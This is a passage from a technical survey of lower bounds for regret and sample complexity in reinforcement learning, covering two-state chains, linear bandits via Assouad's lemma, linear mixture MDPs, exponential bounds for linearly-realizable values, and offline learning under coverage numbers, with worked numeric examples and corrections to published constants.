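| Falling chance of an ordinary action | Chance of still being in state 1 at step 15 | Best gap | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | below 0.01% | 0.0039 | 5,800 |
| 1/10 | 23% | 0.0023 | 71,000 |
| 1/30 | 62% | 0.0014 | 123,000 |
| 1/100 | 87% | 0.0008 | 102,000 |
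| 1/300 | 95% | 0.0004 | 66,000 |

If falls are common, the learner soon lands in state 0 and its later choices rarely matter. If falls are very rare, the noise is so low that the learner can detect even a small gap. A fall probability near 1/H is close to the best compromise.

### The two-state chain of 2010

Both families descend from the chain that Jin and colleagues used in their sketch. The chain comes from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), where the learner competes with the best long-run average reward over T steps. That paper uses the diameter D in place of H. D is the longest expected travel time between two states when the learner takes the fastest route.

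The learner switches between the two states of the chain with probability δ = 4/D per step. In the zero-reward state, one good action raises this probability to δ + ε. Jaksch and colleagues use about S/2 copies of this chain and connect their zero-reward states in a tree, using about half of the actions.

Only one copy contains a good action, so this is a single-change family. To simplify the proof, Jaksch and colleagues merge all the zero-reward states into one. The learner can then try the actions of any copy without travelling, which makes its task easier, so a lower bound for the merged MDP also holds for the original. The merged MDP behaves like a bandit with about SA/4 arms, and the bandit proof leads to

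$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \ge\ 0.015\sqrt{DSAT}\qquad\text{for some MDP, if }T\ge DSA.$$

The theorem also assumes at least ten states, at least ten actions and a diameter of at least 20 log_A S.

The proof supports the stated rate but only about a quarter of the stated constant. Its last line contains the diameter of a single chain, which is D/4, and the number of arms in the merged MDP, which is at most SA/4. Jaksch and colleagues replace these with D and SA without adjusting the constant. For 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 100 and a million steps, the theorem gives a regret of at least 2,100, but the last line of the proof gives about 470.

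*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) shows that the standard proof does not establish a lower bound of order D√(SAT), even though a mistake in this chain affects up to about D later steps. Bartlett and Tewari stated such a bound in 2009, using a one-way version of the diameter that measures only the time needed to reach the most valuable state.

Osband and Van Roy start from a bandit in which every arm gives reward 1 with a small probability δ, except one arm whose probability is slightly higher. Its regret is at least √(δAT)/12, which shrinks with δ because rare events are less noisy. In the two-state chain, each mistake adds about 1/δ times as much regret. Multiplying √δ by 1/δ gives √(1/δ), or √D, whereas Bartlett and Tewari's bound has D. Osband and Van Roy also check that no choice of the chain's other switching probability gives a better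 bound.

According to Osband and Van Roy, the argument for the larger bound probably counts the same loss more than once. A wrong action can reduce the total reward by order D, but only because the learner may then spend about D steps in the state with no reward. It cannot lose anything further during those steps, so a proof that counts a loss of the full D at every step overestimates the total. The survival probability in the product family prevents this error.

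Osband and Van Roy conjectured that some algorithm attains regret of √(DSAT) up to logarithmic factors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, report that Zhang and Ji's 2019 algorithm has a regret bound of this form with the span in place of the diameter D. The span is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under an optimal policy. It never exceeds the diameter, so this result supports the conjecture.

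### Discounted rewards

In a discounted MDP, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some γ below 1. Rewards more than a few multiples of 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) proves a lower bound of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^{1.5} for this setting, up to logarithmic factors.

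He and colleagues arrange two-state chains in a circle. From a chain's zero-reward state, an ordinary action leads to its rewarding state with probability 1 − γ, and the chain's best action does so with slightly higher probability. From the rewarding state, the learner moves to the next chain with probability 1 − γ. Each chain has its own best action, so this is a product family, as they point out when comparing it with the 2010 construction. Liu and Su had earlier obtained the factor (1 − γ)^{−1.5} only in a term that did not grow with S.

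The exponent 1.5 is larger than in the average-reward bound because He and colleagues define regret differently. At each step they add the learner's shortfall in all future discounted reward, so by definition a single loss counts at roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Replacing D by 1/(1 − γ) in √(DSAT) and multiplying by another 1/(1 − γ) gives their rate.

The process never restarts, so the proof cannot fix in advance how many steps the learner spends in each chain. He and colleagues bound the regret over the first K steps in each chain, where K here is a tenth of the average number of steps per chain. During the remaining steps, the learner may by luck collect more reward than an optimal policy would on average. A separate, cruder estimate covers this possibility, and the theorem subtracts it:

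$$\text{average regret}\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{ST}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}}\left(\frac{\sqrt A}{10000}-4\sqrt L\right)-\frac{8S}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here L is a product of two logarithms that grow with T.

The right-hand side is positive only if A exceeds 1.6 billion times L. Under the theorem's other conditions, L is at least several hundred, so the MDP needs more than a trillion actions. For any fixed number of actions, the bound also becomes negative once T is large enough. He and colleagues state the rate for A larger than some logarithmic factor, which hides the size of these constants. The episodic proof of Chen and colleagues avoids the problem because the random starting states, which the learner cannot influence, determine how many episodes each copy gets.

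### Average reward with a simulator

Wang and colleagues study a learner that can sample the next state for any state and action. It must output a policy whose long-run average reward is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that this takes on the order of SAD log(1/δ)/ε² samples.

The family is a modified version of the 2010 chain. For each state-action pair, a reference MDP has a slightly different neighbour in which a different choice is best. To distinguish the two, the learner needs on the order of D log(1/δ)/ε² samples of that pair. Samples of other pairs do not help, so the requirements add up over all SA pairs, as they do over the hidden triples in the single-change proof for episodes.

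The factor D appears because the chain switches states with probability of order 1/D. A gap of g in that probability changes the average reward by about gD, so an error of ε corresponds to g = ε/D. One toss then has a KL divergence of about g²D = ε²/D.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose sample complexity is the span times SA/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound still holds when the span replaces D, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 1/ε.

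## Families for problems with linear structure

The tabular bounds imply that every learner loses a constant fraction of the achievable reward on some MDP until the number of episodes K reaches about HSA. With a billion states, four actions and 30 steps, that is 120 billion episodes. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020) conclude in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* that learning in large problems is intractable without extra structure.

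The extra structure is usually linear. The learner knows a vector of d features for each action (or each state and action), and the mean reward or the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of these features. Only the d weights are unknown. Results from one action then help predict the results of others, so the difficulty of learning should depend on d and hardly at all on S and A.

A lower bound for such a class needs a new hard family, because every instance must satisfy the linearity assumption. The tabular families satisfy it only when d is about as large as the number of state-action pairs, with one indicator feature for each pair.

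### The linear bandit

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector a of d numbers, and its mean reward is ⟨θ, a⟩, the inner product of a with an unknown vector θ. Suppose the actions are all the sign vectors in {−1, 1}^d and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The hard family has 2^d instances, one for each θ in {−Δ, Δ}^d.

With d = 20, there are about a million actions and a million instances. In an unstructured bandit with a million arms, a learner would have little chance of finding the best arm in T = 10,000 rounds, because it could try fewer than 1% of them.

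The proof that regret is of order d√T goes as follows.

1. Compute the regret. The best action copies the signs of θ, and every wrong sign costs 2Δ in that round.
2. Compare neighbours. Flipping entry j of θ changes the mean reward of every action by exactly 2Δ, up or down. For unit-variance Gaussian noise, the KL of one round is half the squared difference, or 2Δ². Over T rounds it is 2TΔ², whatever the learner plays.
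3. Convert to TV. Pinsker's inequality gives a TV of at most Δ√T between neighbours.
4. Apply Assouad's lemma in each round, with a loss of 2Δ per wrong bit. The average regret over the family is at least

$$T\cdot\frac{d\cdot2\Delta}{2}\left(1-\Delta\sqrt T\right)=d\,\Delta\,T\left(1-\Delta\sqrt T\right).$$

5. Choose Δ = 1/(2√T). The TV is then at most 1/2, and the bound is d√T/4.

For d = 20 and T = 10,000, the gap is Δ = 0.005 and the regret is at least 500. A learner that played at random would have a regret of 1,000 on every instance. Dividing the bound by T shows that bringing the average regret per round below ε takes at least d²/(16ε²) rounds, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.05. (Chen, Foster and colleagues point out that a popular general theory of interactive learning gives only d/ε² here.)

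The ordinary bandit proof must average over arms to control how often the learner pulls each one. Here every action gives information about every entry of θ, so the proof doesn't involve pull counts. The cruder form of Assouad's lemma, which uses the largest total variation distance between neighbours, therefore doesn't weaken the bound.

With this much information, the gap can be at most about 1/√T, regardless of the number of entries. In an ordinary bandit with A arms, a larger gap, of order √(A/T), can go undetected, but the learner makes only one mistake per round. The linear learner can get all d signs wrong in the same round, so its losses over T rounds add up to about d√T.

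The constant 1/4 comes from assuming that the learner has all T results in every round. In round t it has only t − 1, so the TV is at most Δ√(t − 1). Gaussian noise also allows an exact calculation. Once the learner knows the other signs, each round gives it one noisy observation of the remaining entry, and it misjudges that entry's sign with probability at least Φ(−Δ√(t − 1)), with Φ as before. The table shows the results for d = 20 and T = 10,000.

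| Calculation | Gap Δ | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook proof, Bretagnolle–Huber | 0.01 | 34 |
| Pinsker, all T results in every round | 0.005 | 500 |
| Pinsker, round by round | 0.0075 | 750 |
| Exact error, round by round | 0.0125 | about 1,060 |

The first row is Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof, which *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) restates with the constant e⁻²/8. The proof counts only the entries the learner gets wrong in at least half the rounds, and it sets the gap so that the KL is 2. The 2026 paper states the result as a lower bound for LinUCB, but the argument applies to every learner.

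The textbook version also allows actions with entries anywhere between −1 and 1, and the bound of d√T/4 still holds. An entry $a_j$ acts like picking the sign + with probability $(1+a_j)/2$, and the version of the lemma by Koch and colleagues covers such fractional guesses without weakening the bound.

### How the set of actions changes the rate

The rate d√T depends on which actions are available. If the actions are instead the d unit vectors, each of which reveals one entry of θ, the problem is an ordinary d-armed bandit and the rate is √(dT). *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* (2014) proves lower bounds of order d√T for the hypercube and √(dT) for the simplex, the set of weighted averages of the unit vectors. Algorithms attain both rates. For the hypercube, *Towards minimax policies for online linear optimization with bandit feedback* (2012) gives an algorithm with regret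 at most 2d√(3T log 2), or about 2.9d√T, even when the unknown vector changes from round to round. Its computing time per round grows linearly in d.

According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, the best known algorithms for k actions have regret of order √(dT log k), up to logarithms of T. When the actions are the 2^d sign vectors, log k is proportional to d and the rate becomes d√T.

On the unit ball, where actions are all vectors of length at most 1, the learner can put its whole length into one entry and learn about that entry alone. The proof then needs the averaged form of Assouad's lemma. The squared entries of an action add up to at most 1, so the KL for an average entry is at most 2Δ²T/d, and Δ can be as large as ½√(d/T). If s is the vector of signs of θ, the regret of action a is at least

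$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt d}{2}\sum_{j=1}^d\left(a_j-\frac{s_j}{\sqrt d}\right)^2,$$

a sum of d terms. For any $a_j$, the values of term j under the two possible signs add up to at least Δ/√d. The version of the lemma for such sums gives a regret of at least d√T/8.

With this gap, θ has length d/(2√T), which is 0.1 in the example. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) points out that the standard proof uses only parameters very close to zero, and shows that the difficulty changes with the size of θ. An algorithm can therefore match the worst case and still do better on instances away from zero. The usual class also requires θ to have length at most 1, so T must be at least of order d². *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) recovers the d√T bound for T ≥ d² from a hypercube prior by a more general method. It also notes that OFUL, an algorithm that keeps an ellipsoid of plausible values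 of θ, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (2026) extends the hidden-sign argument to learners that see only part of each action. Its family has signs with two gaps. One gap shrinks like 1/√T and gives the lower bound its usual growth with T. The other stays constant, and the learner can infer the corresponding sign from both the rewards and the visible parts of the actions. The proof adds the information from these two sources in the exponent of a Bretagnolle–Huber bound. The constant gap adds a term to the lower bound that does not grow with T but can be large if the learner sees little of each action and the rewards are noisy.

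### A chain with a hidden sign vector at each step

In a linear mixture MDP, the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a at step h is ⟨φ(s′|s, a), θ_h⟩, where the learner knows the features φ and has to learn the d weights in θ_h. Zhou and colleagues use the following family.

An episode starts at the first state of a chain. At step h, if the learner is still on the chain, it picks a sign vector a from {−1, 1}^{d−1}. With probability

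$$\frac1H+\langle\mu_h,a\rangle$$

it jumps to a goal state, which gives reward 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise it moves to the next state of the chain, where it gets nothing. Each entry of μ_h is +Δ or −Δ, and each step has its own hidden vector. The family has $2^{(d-1)H}$ instances.

One of the d features supplies the constant 1/H, and the other d − 1 encode the signs. Zhou and colleagues check that the feature and weight vectors stay within the lengths the class allows, because a family outside the class would not prove a lower bound for it.

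For d = 21, H = 30 and K = 1,000,000, Zhou and colleagues set Δ = √(1/(HK))/(4√2), about 0.000032. The best action reaches the goal with probability 3.398% per step, compared with 3.333% for an action with half its signs wrong. As a tabular problem, this would have 32 states and a million actions, and the tabular lower bound would rule out useful learning before about a billion episodes.

The proof turns the MDP into H/2 separate linear bandits.

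1. Price a mistake. A wrong sign at step h lowers the chance of reaching the goal by 2Δ. In the first half of the episode, reaching the goal is worth at least H/3 more than staying on the chain, even if the learner acts optimally afterwards.
2. Allow for learners that have already left the chain. In the first half of the episode, the learner is still on it with probability at least 1/3. Together, the two factors give

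$$V^\star-V^\pi\ \ge\ \frac{H}{10}\sum_{h=1}^{H/2}\Bigl(\max_a\langle\mu_h,a\rangle-\langle\mu_h,\bar a_h\rangle\Bigr),$$

where $\bar a_h$ is the average action of the policy π at step h when it is still on the chain.

3. Isolate one step. As in the tabular product family, tell the learner the hidden vectors of all other steps. What remains is a linear bandit with at most one observation per episode, which is a coin toss with success probability near 1/H.
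4. Bound the information. The variance of such a toss is only about 1/H, so one toss has a KL of at most 16HΔ² between neighbours. Over K episodes this is 1/2 for the chosen Δ, and Pinsker gives a TV of at most 1/2. The learner therefore gets each sign wrong with probability at least 1/4 on average, and the regret of each bandit is at least (d − 1)ΔK/2, or (d − 1)√(K/H)/(8√2).
5. Add up the H/2 bandits and multiply by H/10:

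$$\text{average regret}\ \ge\ \frac{(d-1)\sqrt{H^3K}}{160\sqrt2}.$$

In the example this is about 14,500. Most of the looseness comes from steps 1 and 2 and the choice of Δ. The tighter calculation used for the tabular product family gives close to 300,000.

In the bandit step, the printed proof counts Δ for a wrong sign instead of 2Δ, and its last line drops a factor of 1/2 from the total variation distance. These two errors cancel, so the stated constant is correct. Step 2 also has an error. It uses a lower bound of 1/3 on the chance of staying on the chain for all H steps, but that chance can be as low as about 0.26. The proof only needs the chance of staying on the chain for the first half of the episode, which is always above 1/2.

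Zhou and colleagues state the lower bound as dH√T, where T = HK is the total number of steps over K episodes, so it equals d√(H³K). It has the same H^{3/2} dependence as the tabular bounds for step-dependent transitions, with d in place of √(SA). Each sign has a gap of about 1/√(HK), and in each episode the learner can get about dH signs wrong, with reward of order H at stake for each. Multiplying these factors by the K episodes gives the rate.

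The bound requires K ≥ (d − 1)²H/2, or 6,000 episodes in the example, so that the signs can change the probability 1/H only slightly. UCRL-VTR⁺, an algorithm by the same three researchers, matches the bound up to logarithms if d ≥ H and T ≥ d⁴H² + d³H³. The example meets neither condition. Its T is 30 million, and the second condition requires about 425 million. Even without constants and logarithms, the terms of the algorithm's upper bound on regret that do not depend on T come to 20 million, close to the largest possible regret of 30 million. The lower bound does not determine how well a learner can do in this range.

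The same chain, with slightly different features, also gives the rate d√(H³K) for linear MDPs. These have transition probabilities ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩, where the features φ are known and μ_h is unknown, and rewards that are also linear in φ.

Part of the dependence on H comes from the scale of the rewards. If the reward is at most 1/H per step, and so at most 1 per episode, the bound becomes d√(HK). The remaining √H comes from having a separate hidden vector at every step. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Horizon-free Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, study the case with rewards of at most 1/H and one weight vector for all steps, where an adversary may change the rewards between episodes. They prove a lower bound of order d√K, up to logarithms, and their algorithm nearly attains it when the number of states is finite. If the number of states is unbounded, they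 show that a factor of √H returns.

### When only the optimal values are linear

A weaker assumption than linear transitions is that the optimal action-values are linear, so that Q*(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ for known features φ. Here Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number of samples needed is not polynomial in d in general, even though the learner has only d unknown weights. The proofs use a single-change family, which hides one action among exponentially many, so there are no independent bits whose contributions could be summed.

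These families rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In d dimensions, at most d unit vectors can be mutually perpendicular, but about $e^{\gamma^2d/8}$ unit vectors can have pairwise inner products between −γ and γ. Each action is assigned one of these vectors, and θ contains the vector of the hidden best action. The vectors of all other actions are then almost perpendicular to it.

This alone would not make learning hard. In a linear bandit with these actions, each reward reveals an inner product with θ, and the learner can combine many such rewards to find θ. In an MDP, the learner may not get this information, because Q* includes the reward from acting optimally later, which the learner does not see until it knows how to act optimally.

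*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) uses a family of hard MDPs with γ = 1/6. Each has m states and m actions, each labelled with one of the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$, and a terminal state.

- In state i, an ordinary action j leads to state j with probability $p=\langle v_i,v_j\rangle+2\gamma$, which is between 1/6 and 1/2. Otherwise the episode is effectively over. The reward is −2γp.
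- The hidden action * ends the episode and gives reward $\langle v_i,v_*\rangle+2\gamma$. It is the best action in every state.
- Action i in state i also ends the episode, with a reward of 1/8.

The rewards make the optimal values linear. The value of state j under optimal play is $\langle v_j,v_*\rangle+2\gamma$, so an ordinary action is worth

$$-2\gamma p+p\bigl(\langle v_j,v_*\rangle+2\gamma\bigr)=p\,\langle v_j,v_*\rangle.$$

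The learner knows everything except $v_*$, which enters linearly. The immediate rewards of ordinary actions do not depend on $v_*$ until the last step, where every reward equals the linear formula.

The learner thus gets information about the hidden action in only two ways. It can take that action, or it can reach the last step alive. Each ordinary step ends the episode with probability at least 1/2, so the learner reaches step H with probability at most $2^{-(H-1)}$. It takes fewer than two actions per episode, on average, before the episode ends. In a reference MDP with no hidden action, n episodes therefore contain fewer than 2n relevant actions in expectation, which average less than 2n/m per label. Averaged over the m instances, the chance of learning anything is at most

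$$\frac{2n}{m}+\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}.$$

For d = 4,000 and H = 30, m is about 1.08 million, and after 50,000 episodes this chance is still below 10%. But m = e^{d/288} grows slowly with d, and the construction has fewer than two actions until d is about 200. Wang and colleagues' theorem is therefore about growth. It shows that a learner needs $2^{c\min(d,H)}$ samples to get within 0.05 of the best value, where c is an unspecified constant.

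The best action is better than any other by at least 1/24 in every state, and one try reveals it, so the difficulty does not come from the size of the gap. The KL between the reference and a hard instance is infinite, so the usual conversion from KL to TV gives no useful bound. The proof instead bounds the TV directly by the probability that the learner ever sees a difference between the two.

A simulator removes the obstacle in this family. It lets the learner start from the last step, where rewards reveal inner products with $v_*$, and about d well-chosen queries determine the vector. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) had shown that a simulator is not enough if some gaps may be tiny. In its family, the states form a tree and all transitions are deterministic. The advantage of the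 hidden action is at least 1/4 at the first step but shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. At the last step, the rewards are random with an exponentially small signal. The learner can either search through the actions or take enough samples at the last step to detect the signal, and both require exponentially many queries.

Their proof also starts from a symmetric reference MDP. Suppose there are k actions and the learner makes n ≤ k/4 queries. Then there is an action that the learner queries with probability at most 1/4 in the reference MDP. Weisz and colleagues show that when this action becomes the hidden one, the probability of missing it is at least 3/4 of its reference value, so the learner misses it with probability at least 9/16. A learner that must usually name the hidden action must make at least 9n/32 queries on average. This gives a lower bound of $\min(e^{\Omega(d)},\Omega(2^H))$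 queries, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor.

The problem is easier for short horizons. Weisz and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs about $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries to come within δ of the best value, which is polynomial in d for any fixed H.

| Smallest gap between the best action and the others | With a simulator | By interaction |
|---|---|---|
| May be exponentially small | Exponential | Exponential |
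| At least a constant | Polynomial | Exponential |

The second row differs from tabular problems, where a simulator changes the known sample complexity very little. Similar exponential bounds exist for learning from a fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues also prove that a learner can succeed by interaction with polynomially many samples if the gap is constant and the learner's shortfall does not concentrate on rare states. Their hard family violates the second condition for some policies.

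Both constructions need the number of actions to grow exponentially with d or a power of d. Wang and colleagues left open in 2021 whether learning with linear optimal values alone still requires exponentially many samples when the number of actions is polynomial.

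## Learning from a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset contains N records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The data policy, which the learner does not control, produced these records. Most of the theory assumes that they are drawn independently, with state s and action a appearing together with probability μ(s, a).

In the interactive proofs, the hard part was bounding how often the learner visits each place. Here the expected number of visits is Nμ(s, a) whatever the learner does, so if μ is the same in two instances M and M′, the KL between the two datasets is simply

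$$\mathrm{KL}(P_M\|P_{M'})=N\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_M(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p_{M'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr),$$

where p is the distribution of the reward and next state. The proof designer also gets a new freedom, since the data policy is now part of the hard instance. A designer who leaves an important action out of the data altogether can make every learner fail for any N, as in the three-state MDP. A useful bound therefore has to limit how bad the data policy may be.

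### The coverage number

The usual limit comes from Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Let d\*(s, a) be the share of its time that an optimal policy spends taking action a in state s. The coverage number C is the largest ratio between this share and the share in the data:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\star(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Papers call C the single-policy concentrability coefficient. The optimal policy's shares of visits to each state-action pair add up to 1, and so do the data's, so C is at least 1. It equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy, as in imitation. If C = 5, every state-action pair the optimal policy visits appears in the data at least a fifth as often as it would under that policy.

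The data need not cover actions that the optimal policy never takes. Older conditions were much stronger because they required the data to cover every policy's visits well. If the data distribution gives every state-action pair probability at least $\mu_{\min}$, then C is at most $1/\mu_{\min}$.

A lower bound for coverage C applies to pairs of an MDP and a data policy with coverage number at most C. Changing the optimal action changes d\*, so the designer has to check that the coverage number is at most C in every instance.

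### Ten states and a neglected action

In each of ten states, the learner can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, or an uncertain action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ. A separate bit for each state sets the sign, so there are 1,024 instances. The learner knows everything except these bits. It outputs a policy, which then takes one action in a state drawn uniformly at random.

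The data policy also visits the states equally often, but it takes the uncertain action only one time in five, so taking that action in any given state makes up 1/50 of all its visits. Where the uncertain action is optimal, its share under an optimal policy is 1/10, a ratio of 5. Where the safe action is optimal, the ratio is 1/10 to 4/50, or 1.25. The coverage number is therefore at most 5.

With N = 20,000 samples, the dataset contains each uncertain action about 400 times. With δ = 0.0125, each uncertain action is equivalent to one of the ten coins from the section on Assouad's lemma, with the same gap and number of tosses. The KL between neighbours is again about 0.5, so the learner gets each bit wrong with probability at least 1/4 on average. A wrong choice loses δ in a state that comes up one time in ten, so the average loss is at least 10 × (δ/10) × 1/4 = δ/4, or about 0.003.

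For S states and any C ≥ 2, the gap δ = ¼√(SC/N) keeps the KL between neighbours at about 1/2 and gives

$$\text{average loss}\ \ge\ \frac1{16}\sqrt{\frac{SC}{N}},$$

up to a small error, because the KL of one observation is only approximately 8δ². The number of times each uncertain action appears in the data is random, but its distribution is the same in all instances, so it reveals nothing about the bits.

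In the example with C = 5, the best possible learner takes the uncertain action wherever its average reward exceeds 1/2, and loses about 0.0039 on average. A learner that ignores the data and always takes the safe action loses 0.00625 on average, so the 20,000 samples reduce the average loss by less than half.

The table shows what happens when the data policy neglects the uncertain action more or less, with S and N unchanged.

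| Coverage number C | Observations of each uncertain action | Gap δ | Lower bound on average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.0125 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.03 |

A learner that could choose its own actions would use all 20,000 samples on the uncertain ones and try each 2,000 times, regardless of how often the data policy takes them.

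### When the data are nearly perfect

Rashidinejad and colleagues use the same rewards and data policy for C ≥ 2, but replace Assouad's lemma with Fano's inequality, which bounds the probability of identifying the right instance among many. To apply it, they keep only a subset of at least $e^{S/8}$ sign vectors, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the states, so that a good policy would identify the instance. With their constants, the argument gives a positive bound only for 16 states or more, while the Assouad calculation has no such minimum. For large S, their bound is about one-twentieth of √(SC/N)/16.

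For one-step problems with at least two states, their full result is that the loss on some instance is at least a constant times

$$\min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{S(C-1)}{N}}+\frac SN\right)\qquad\text{for every }C\ge1.$$

Obtaining the factor C − 1 requires a second construction, for C between 1 and 2. The learner starts with probability 2 − C in an extra state that offers only one action. The other S states share the remaining probability C − 1, and the data contain their two actions equally often. Each uncertain action then appears about N(C − 1)/(SC) times, so the learner cannot detect a gap of order √(SC/((C − 1)N)). This gap is larger than before, but it matters only with probability C − 1, so the expected loss is of order √(S(C − 1)/N). The term S/N is the loss that remains at C = 1, due to states that do not appear in the data.

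One algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and does not need C as an input. It estimates each action's average reward, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer observations, and chooses the action with the highest result. Without the penalty, a poor action that appears once in the dataset and happens to give a reward of 1 can look like the best one.

Copying the data policy's most frequent action is not a good substitute, because it can fail when there is more than one state. With a single state and C below 2, the data policy takes the optimal action more than half of the time, so the loss falls exponentially in N. With two states, the data policy can take a wrong action slightly more often than the optimal one in a state that comes up with probability just under C − 1. As N grows, the wrong action almost surely becomes the most frequent one in the data for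 that state, and the loss approaches a value just under C − 1 instead of zero.

### Many steps

In an MDP with discount factor γ, rewards matter for about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for C ≥ 2 the loss is at least of order √(SC/((1 − γ)³N)), unless N is so small that the loss reaches its maximum of about 1/(1 − γ).

The family has S/4 copies of a small MDP in which a single choice leads to a good or a bad state, where the learner stays for about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Two effects produce the power of 1 − γ in the bound. First, the choice makes up only about a fraction 1 − γ of the data, which raises the largest undetectable gap between the choices to about √(SC/((1 − γ)N)). Second, a wrong choice loses about 1/(1 − γ) times the gap.

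The authors' own algorithm needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as this bound. Chen and colleagues show that a better algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities and plans with penalties, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. They also give a different proof of the lower bound. No learner can be reliably within ε of the best value unless N is at least of order

$$\frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

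In their family, the data policy undersamples states instead of actions. S − 1 states give a reward of 1 per step, and a fallback state gives 4/7. In each high-reward state, one of two actions gives a slightly better chance of staying. A learner that leaves moves to the fallback state with probability 1 − 1/C, and otherwise to a random high-reward state. The policy starts in a high-reward state, but most of the data come from the fallback state, and each high-reward state makes up only 1/(C(S − 1)) of the data. The coverage number is then between C and 2C.

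For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the better action leaves the state with probability 0.77% per step and the worse one with probability 1.23%. The KL divergence between these two outcome distributions is about 0.001 per observation, so the learner needs roughly a thousand observations of an action to tell which kind it is. With 20 states that give reward and C = 5, each action in each of these states makes up 0.5% of the data, so N is around 200,000.

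The hidden bits affect the transitions, so they could also affect how often the data policy visits each state, and the learner could then read the bits off the visit counts. The construction prevents this by having the data policy pick each of the two actions with probability 1/2. From every state, the policy then stays with probability exactly γ and otherwise draws the next state from the same distribution, so the visit shares are the same in every instance.

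### Linear features

Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, study linear MDPs, where a ratio of visit shares is a poor measure of coverage because data on one action help to predict others. They measure coverage by directions in feature space. For step h, let $\Lambda_h$ be the sum over the data of $\phi\phi^\top$, where φ is the feature vector of the recorded state and action, with each term divided by the variance of the optimal value at the next state. Let $\bar\phi_h$ be the optimal policy's average feature vector. Their yardstick is

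$$\sqrt d\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\bar\phi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\bar\phi_h}.$$

This quantity is large when the optimal policy relies on directions that the data rarely cover. When the dataset has more than a constant times d³ episodes, there is a family of linear MDPs such that every learner has an expected loss of at least a constant times this quantity on some MDP in the family.

A one-step version shows where the expression comes from. Take the linear bandit with unit-variance noise and a hidden vector θ = Δu, where u is a vector of d signs. The learner may play any sign vector or any unit vector, but the data contain only the unit vectors, N/d times each. If a policy's average action is $\bar a$, its loss is

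$$\Delta\bigl(d-\langle u,\bar a\rangle\bigr)=\Delta\sum_{j=1}^d|u_j-\bar a_j|,$$

because every entry of $\bar a$ lies between −1 and 1. So the loss equals Δ times the distance between the hidden signs and the average action, and Assouad's lemma applies directly in the form that Koch and colleagues proved for fractional guesses. Flipping a sign gives a KL of 2NΔ²/d. With Δ = ½√(d/N) this is 1/2, the TV is at most 1/2, and the average loss is at least

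$$\frac{d\Delta}{2}=\frac{d^{3/2}}{4\sqrt N}.$$

Here Λ is N/d times the identity matrix and the optimal action is u, so the yardstick is $d^{3/2}/\sqrt N$ and the bound is exactly a quarter of that. For d = 20 and N = 20,000, the loss is at least 0.158, while the best action has value 0.316. If the data had contained sign vectors, each sample would have given information about all 20 entries, and the same proof would give a bound of only 0.035.

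The condition on d³ arises because the class requires feature and weight vectors to have length at most 1. Rescaling the sign vectors to length 1 increases the length of θ to dΔ, which is at most 1 only if N ≥ d³/4.

The lower bound depends on the particular MDP and dataset, but Yin and colleagues point out that it holds only for their family of MDPs as a whole, so a large bound does not prove that a given MDP is hard. Their algorithm's loss matches the bound up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms, provided that the features are non-negative, the data explore every direction and there are enough episodes.

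In a tabular MDP, d becomes SA and the algorithm's main term is at most of order √(H³SAC/N) for N recorded episodes. This is worse by a factor of √A than the best known tabular rate, √(H³SC/N), which is cited from earlier work. To come within ε of the best policy, an interactive learner needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and an offline learner needs about H³SC/ε², with the coverage number C replacing the number of actions A.

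### From average loss to the chance of failure

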